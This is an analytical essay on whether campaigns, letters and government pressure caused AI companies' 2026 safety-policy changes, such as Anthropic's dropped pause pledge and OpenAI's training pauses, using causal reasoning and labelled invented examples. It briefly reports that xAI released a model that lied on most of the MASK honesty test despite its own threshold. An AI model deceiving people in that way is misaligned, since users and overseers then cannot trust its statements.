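The negotiating notes might come out in the court case over the label. Without such evidence, the safest conclusion is that Anthropic would probably have dropped the pledge at about the same time even without the dispute.

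That conclusion concerns only the dispute over military use. Anthropic named the "anti-regulatory political climate" as a reason for the change, so it has acknowledged a more general government influence. The administration's attitude to AI may have led both to Hegseth's threats and to the absence of federal safety rules. If so, it was a common cause of the ultimatum and the new policy, and the denial of a direct link could still be true. Had Hegseth's threats alone been absent, Anthropic would probably still have dropped the pledge. Under an administration that imposed safeguards on every developer, it would have lost much of its argument for doing so.

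The analysis of OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024 applied the same tests to a change that safety advocates welcomed.

| | OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected cause | Vox's reporting | The Pentagon's threats |
| Company's account | Staff had been fixing the papers for a month | The change was unrelated |
| Evidence of earlier work | Two executives' statements, no draft | An employee's statement and long documents ready that day, no draft |
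| Fit between the demand and the change | Close | Poor |
| Probable effect of the pressure | Earlier and wider concessions | Little or none |

Neither company's word is enough to establish why it changed its policy. Anthropic's account is more believable, mainly because of the finished documents and because its change poorly matched the Pentagon's demand. Blaming the Pentagon because the dates coincided would also mean crediting PauseAI with Google's September 2025 framework.

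### The July incident and what followed

OpenAI's incident clearly did affect the company's behaviour, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change was due to the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |
| Late July | Altman says that the incident forced OpenAI to pause training |
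| 28 July | Employees of several AI companies publish their letter |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused part of its training for two weeks |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into the incident |
| 12 September | Anthropic pledges to give outside evaluators a place inside the company, and OpenAI then promises to match it |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training again after further problems with its agents |
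| 30 September | A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirms an inquiry into several AI companies |

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast to control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that progress. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Fortune, 2026).

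It is uncertain whether the letter influenced the companies' new policies. The incident led to both, so the letter and the policies would have appeared together even if the letter had no effect.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose an incident raises the chance of an employees' letter from 20% to 80%, and the chance of new safety policies from 10% to 70%. The letters themselves have no effect at all. In 100 periods with an incident and 100 without, the expected numbers are:

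| | Periods with a letter | Of these, periods with new policies | Periods without a letter | Of these, periods with new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 80 | 56 | 20 | 14 |
| No incident | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 100 | 22 |

New policies appear in 58% of periods with a letter but only 22% of periods without one. The formula for the probability of necessity gives (0.58 − 0.22) ÷ 0.58, or about 62%, although the true figure is zero. Comparing only periods with an incident removes the error, because new policies appear in 70% of those periods with or without a letter. An analyst can't make that comparison for July 2026, because there was only one incident and one letter.

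### Redrawing the arrows

The dates suggest that the simple diagram is incomplete. Anthropic called for a pause mechanism almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The signatories did not mention the incident in their statement, and their main worry was the automation of research. Rapid progress in AI may therefore be a common cause that led separately to the incident, the letter and the policies.

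The organisers may also have started work on the letter before the incident became public. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Shocked employees could sign within a week, but agreeing on a text that senior people at rival companies would accept usually takes longer. A draft or an invitation to sign dated before 21 July would show that the incident did not cause the letter, though the incident may have prompted many people to sign.

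The companies' leaders may also have influenced the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios, and Amodei and Kaplan both signed it. Kaplan had already used its argument that no company could safely slow down alone in February, to defend dropping the pledge to pause. A chief executive who signs a letter and then acts on it has not necessarily given in to pressure. The pressure that could have changed a company's policy came from the many signatories who did not run that company.

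The official inquiries also fall into different categories. Hawley's inquiry was about the incident, but Axios reported in September that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. If that is right, the disclosure cannot have prompted the FTC's inquiry, and the FTC was a concurrent pressure on both companies when they made their promises.

### Looking for the letter's own effect

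The letter's publication poorly explains OpenAI's first pause. Altman attributed the pause to the incident, and he seems to have mentioned it before the letter came out. Executives may have seen the letter while it was circulating, but the signatories did not ask any company to stop training. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, emphasises that they wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown later. The signatories also had coordinated action in mind, whereas OpenAI decided on its August and September pauses alone and for its own systems.

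The pledge of 12 September is a better candidate. Amodei made it in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title closely resembles the letter's. He proposed embedded outside evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The signatories wanted something close to the last two, but they had not requested the evaluators, which were all that Anthropic committed to. The letter may have influenced how Amodei presented his proposals, though he had signed it himself and would probably have used similar language anyway.

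Anthropic also had its own reasons to consider outside evaluators. In February, it had promised that independent experts would review some of its risk reports with little or no redaction, and said it was already running trials. The pledge to place evaluators inside the company goes further but develops the same idea, and it resembles the February policy more closely than it resembles the letter.

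Timing cannot separate the effect of OpenAI's disclosure from that of the letter. Anthropic's pledge came 53 days after the disclosure and 46 days after the letter, and any explanation that fits one gap will fit the other. OpenAI's promise has a more obvious immediate cause, since Altman said his company would match Anthropic's pledge. The letter could have contributed to OpenAI's promise only if it had first contributed to Anthropic's pledge or had made OpenAI more willing to follow.

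The letter could have had this second effect by showing each company what people at the others thought. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms." He also hoped that companies would start designing such mechanisms voluntarily. What Anthropic and OpenAI later did was closer to this hope than to anything in the statement itself. Employees had reasoned similarly in the Pentagon dispute. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their view that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

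If the letter worked in this way, executives should have discussed it when they decided whether to act first. A message from Amodei arguing that OpenAI would follow because its chief scientist had signed would come close to proving the letter's influence. A plan for embedded evaluators dated early July would be strong evidence against that influence. Hawley demanded drafts and decision records from Meta in 2025, and a similar request to OpenAI could produce its records.

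Companies can also be compared by how many of their employees signed. Andrew Trask counted names on the website on the evening of 28 July and took the size of each workforce from LinkedIn. thezvi reproduces his figures:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

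Anthropic had the largest share and made its pledge first. OpenAI had the next largest and followed. This order is what one would expect if pressure from staff mattered, but three companies can fill the first two places in only six ways, so the match would occur by chance one time in six.

The comparison is also confounded, because the number of signatures may reflect how much a company already wanted to change. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI risk, and its leaders had endorsed a pause mechanism before the letter existed. Both would produce more signatures and an earlier pledge. The incident at OpenAI gave its staff a reason to sign and its executives a reason to act.

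The signers did not all want the same thing. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take. An executive who wanted to satisfy both would not have known which policy to adopt.

Meta and Google would make better tests of the letter's effect because their leaders had committed themselves less. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the idea of pacing development, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. Yet Meta's chief scientist and senior people at Google had signed the letter. If either company now admitted embedded evaluators after its own staff had pressed for them, and its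 records showed no such plan before 28 July, there would be stronger evidence that the letter caused the change than there is at Anthropic or OpenAI. The analyst would still have to rule out that the company was imitating those two, and the incident would remain part of the explanation because executives at Meta and Google had read about it too.

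## Credit claims, company denials and campaigns that failed or were reversed

The people who know most about why a company changed a safety policy usually stand to gain from a particular explanation. Excluding them all would leave an analyst with almost nobody to ask, so it is more useful to consider what each would have said if the opposite were true.

### What each witness gains

A victory brings campaigners donations and members, so they often claim one on weak evidence. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said in July 2026 that its survey of AI companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions," according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. His evidence was that more than half the companies (five of nine) had answered the latest survey, although few had shown interest at first. Their answering suggests that somebody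 at those companies cares about the institute's grades, but it doesn't show that any company changed a rule to improve its grade.

Campaigners sometimes credit companies for changes the campaigners pushed for. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, a campaigner explains why the charity Mercy for Animals "commends" the restaurant chain Popeyes for a promise on chicken welfare. The praise shows Popeyes and its competitors that they can get good publicity by leading and will face a campaign if they lag. A group that wants another meeting with executives has a similar reason to call a concession voluntary, as AIWI may have done with Anthropic's whistleblowing policy. Such praise may not achieve much, since Wang, Datta and Dickerson found that good press was rarely a strong motive for the companies in their interviews. The one notable exception was an employer that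 wanted to live up to a public ethics award.

Executives may deny yielding because they expect that visibly giving in will attract another campaign. Research by Charles Eesley, Katherine DeCelles and Michael Lenox found that this happens only with the most extreme protests and boycotts. strategy+business' *Sorting through Corporate Protest Tactics* reports that, with milder tactics, a record of cooperating with investors seemed to protect a company from later disputes. But executives who expect another campaign will still deny yielding. They may also do so because a direct response lends weight to the critics' complaint, as McDonnell and King point out, or because they want to avoid setting precedents that others could hold them to, as one of Wang, Datta and Dickerson's interviewees said.

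A company may also say that it "listened" when a law left it little choice. Several interviewees described going beyond current rules to prepare for stricter ones or to persuade regulators that self-regulation was enough. A change meant to persuade regulators only works if it looks voluntary, so the company will probably describe it that way. The analyst can check that description against the dates and wording of pending bills.

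Reporters want their stories to have had results. They may write in a headline that a company acted "after" a report, which can be accurate about the order of events while leaving readers to assume that the report was the cause. Former staff may own equity, work for a competitor or need to justify having resigned. They also lose access to internal drafts when they leave, which limited what Daniel Kokotajlo could know about OpenAI's exit paperwork.

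### Statements against the speaker's interest

American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for some statements by absent witnesses that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. A likelihood ratio captures the same idea. Suppose an NGO's director comments on a company's new policy, with these invented probabilities:

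| What the director says | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our campaign caused the change" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| "The company was already making the change" | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 |

If the odds start even, the first statement raises the probability that what she says is true to 60%, and the second raises it to 91%. Directors make the second kind less often, but it is much better evidence.

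Candour is good evidence for a claim only if the speaker also knows whether the claim is true. When AIWI published OpenAI's unverified claim that it was already revising its whistleblowing policy, AIWI's candour was good evidence only that OpenAI had said so.

An admission is weaker evidence when it serves the speaker's interest, and that interest is easy to misjudge. OpenAI still needed the consent of two attorneys general when it thanked them in May 2025, so its thanks were weaker evidence of defeat than they appeared. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as writing that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." This is an awkward thing to say about a company that tests its own models, but it was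 also part of his explanation for why Anthropic abandoned the policy's binding commitments in February 2026, so it deserves less weight than an admission that gained him nothing. Andy Stone's confirmation that Meta had cut its chatbot rules after Reuters' questions is stronger evidence, because it is hard to see how crediting a reporter helped Meta.

### Leaked, sealed and court-disclosed records

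An email written before a dispute is usually better evidence than an interview given after it, but someone chose to release it. A leaker may hand over only the three worst messages in a thread of forty. Lawyers also quote selectively in court filings, as New Mexico's did with Meta's messages. The analyst should look for the full exhibit behind a quotation and check what the other side filed in reply.

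The public list of filings in a lawsuit often shows that a sealed document exists, who filed it and when, but not what it contains. Courts seal trade secrets and personal details as well as embarrassing material, so secrecy alone should not count against the company. While the document is sealed, analysts can write down what it would have to contain to change their conclusion.

One interviewee remarked on the fear of legal discovery, which may limit the records later researchers can find. A company with damaging records has more reason to settle before it must produce them, so the worst records may be the least likely to appear. Staff who expect a lawsuit may also put less in writing. An absence of incriminating emails is therefore weaker evidence at a company that lawyers have pursued for years.

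### Failed campaigns and base rates

People rarely write a careful history of an open letter that a company ignored, because they usually look for causes after a policy changes. A collection of case studies therefore makes campaigns look more effective than they are. The interview study has this problem too, because Wang, Datta and Dickerson set out to learn from past successes.

Research on large sets of campaigns partly corrects for it. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports Brayden King's finding that about 25% of 133 boycotts, which targeted 177 firms between 1990 and 2005, won a concession. The other Kellogg figure, 22% of 210 boycotts, is close. But King included only boycotts that caught the attention of five national newspapers. If, for illustration, three boycotts went unreported for every one in his sample, and 5% of the unreported ones won a concession,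 then about 53 of the 532 boycotts, or 10%, would have succeeded.

Lenox and Eesley studied 552 environmental campaigns against 273 American firms between 1988 and 2003. Activists were less likely to target smaller and less visible firms, so the targeted firms are not a random sample. McDonnell and King cite the economist David Baron's suggestion that a firm may avoid becoming a target by publicising its good works, which would be another source of selection.

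Some successes are also missing from the data. Amer and Bonardi note that most studies look at how firms react to attacks, although firms may regulate themselves to prevent one. If a developer publishes its test results because it saw a competitor suffer for hiding them, outside pressure has changed its policy, but concession rates will not include the change because no campaign targeted that developer.

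The studies also measure different outcomes. Research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) classed a company's response to a shareholder resolution as "positive" if the company negotiated to have the resolution withdrawn, for example by promising a report. That would hardly satisfy someone who wanted the company to stop selling a product. McDonnell and King measured firms' publicity about their good works after 221 boycotts, which is evidence of a reaction but not of a concession. Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving* reports increases of up to 30% in highly reputable companies' philanthropy. King and Soule (2007) studied protests and share prices, so their work shows how activists gain leverage but not how often companies yield.

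A forecast made while a well-publicised campaign is still running can reasonably start from a 25% concession rate and then adjust for the case. King (2008) found that boycotts succeed more often when they attract heavy coverage, especially against companies with falling sales and earlier damage to their reputations. Boston College's *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* adds that firms respond more to groups that are wealthier, make requests the public seems to find legitimate, or target several companies at once. These rates may be out of date. King's sample ends in 2005, ten years before OpenAI was founded, and, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, he has wondered whether the growth of activism is diluting its effect.

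Once a company has changed its policy, the analyst needs a different prior, the probability that the pressure was necessary. This also depends on how often companies make such changes without pressure. If that rate is 5%, the formula for the probability of necessity gives (0.25 − 0.05) ÷ 0.25, or 80%. If it is 15%, the result is 40%. Nobody knows the true rate, so the analyst should try both priors. If the evidence in the case has a likelihood ratio of 14, the probabilities rise to 98% and 90%, and the choice of prior hardly matters. If the ratio is only 1.5, they rise to 86% and 50%, and the conclusion depends mostly on a guess about how often other companies make such changes without pressure.

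### Whether scrutiny holds AI companies to their promises

No comparable study gives a concession rate for AI developers, and existing research is mixed on how much pressure achieves. All 16 people in the interview study mentioned the fear of bad press, but ten also said that responsible AI ultimately came second to a useful product and financial success. One said that excitement about generative AI had mostly strengthened the urge to innovate. There is little evidence on organised activism. Wang, Datta and Dickerson say that nobody raised collective action, but also report that one interviewee mentioned boycotts and grassroots campaigns that had shifted company priorities.

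A 2025 study of the White House commitments by Wang, Huang and colleagues found that companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, and that the six top scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The White House may have approached the most capable companies first, and those companies already had safety teams and published more about their work, so their high scores are weak evidence that signing changed what they did. The White House also set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

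The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. This was the index's fourth edition, so at least some of these changes happened while the institute was publicly grading the companies.

The institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and its seven reviewers include Stuart Russell, who backed AIWI's campaign, and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, which helped to organise the July 2026 employees' letter. Evidence that voluntary promises fail helps anyone arguing for binding laws, but it is inconvenient for an organisation that wants donors to believe its grades influence companies. Whichever interest is stronger, readers can check the finding by comparing the old and new versions of the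 companies' frameworks. The grades, such as Anthropic's C+, depend much more on the panel's judgement.

The retreat shows that scrutiny was not enough to preserve the pledges, though scrutiny may still have delayed their removal or saved other promises. Assessing the effect of a campaign to keep a policy therefore requires a counterfactual, just as it does for a campaign to change one.

A company can also keep a rule without applying it. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, reports that xAI published its overdue framework in August 2025, which barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, arguing that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. If The Midas Project's criticism helped to get the framework published, the framework still did not stop the next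 release.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In June 2018, Google said it would not renew its Project Maven contract and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It removed the pledge in February 2025.

Google's withdrawal from Maven and its pledge should be judged separately. The company's later reversal could not undo the withdrawal, but the pledge restrained Google only while it was in force. Its removal doesn't show that the employees' protests failed in 2018. The protests deserve credit for any extra time the pledge was in force because of them. If Google would otherwise have adopted the same pledge in 2020 and dropped it when it actually did, the protests added about two years.

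Google's removal of its pledge is also weak evidence that the pledge was insincere. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Only Google had faced the Maven protests, so the four companies were probably responding to shared pressures such as competition or demand from governments.

The pledge was also not unusually short-lived by any known standard. A funder in 2018 who assumed a 10% chance of removal each year would have given it about an even chance of lasting as long as it did. Funders who assume a concession is permanent will overestimate what their money achieved.

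### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In October 2026, Anthropic partly retreated from a draft federal law within two days of its publication. Anthropic had shared the draft with congressional offices, and Politico published it on Friday 16 October. The draft was not a safety policy, but the case is useful because Anthropic responded so quickly. *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the company first defended the draft's contents as "sensible policies". On Sunday 18 October, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered what he called the four main criticisms. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) quotes his statement at length.

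| Subject of criticism | What the draft said | What Cimino offered |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Federal rules would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | New wording, with a clearer role for states |
| Blocking a dangerous model | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court | Further dialogue |
| Risk threshold | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | To re-evaluate it, with no new figure |
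| Changes since the summer's incidents | Courts could also halt a developer's internal use of a model | Later proposals on incident reports and outside evaluators |

The public criticism almost certainly prompted the statement, since Cimino answered it point by point. But Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published its criticism on Monday 19 October. That published criticism came too late to cause a promise made on the Sunday, so it fails the hoop test.

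*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called its wording on state laws "not precise enough". Cimino said new wording would better match the framework Anthropic had published in June, but did not say that the company had changed its mind. A company that wanted to give way without admitting it would say the same. However, the framework supports his account, because it had already made overriding state laws conditional on a strict federal system. The leak may have led Anthropic to correct a draft that went further than its stated position, which would be a smaller effect than changing the position.

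Anthropic offered least on the power to block models, where it had more at stake. In June, the Commerce Department had ordered the company to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release. The company may also have had a principled reason. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He added that limiting emergency powers might make sense to someone who feared a president would abuse them.

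Some of the pressure was to narrow the bill. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, complained that the draft could cover much of Silicon Valley and harm startups, according to a Russian report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). Revising the bill to cover fewer companies would be a concession to Sacks, not to the safety advocates.

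On 5 November, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), still described the original threshold and the override of state laws. By then, the safety advocates had won a promise to rewrite one part of a draft. To measure any larger gain, an analyst would need to compare the revised text with both the leaked draft and the June framework.
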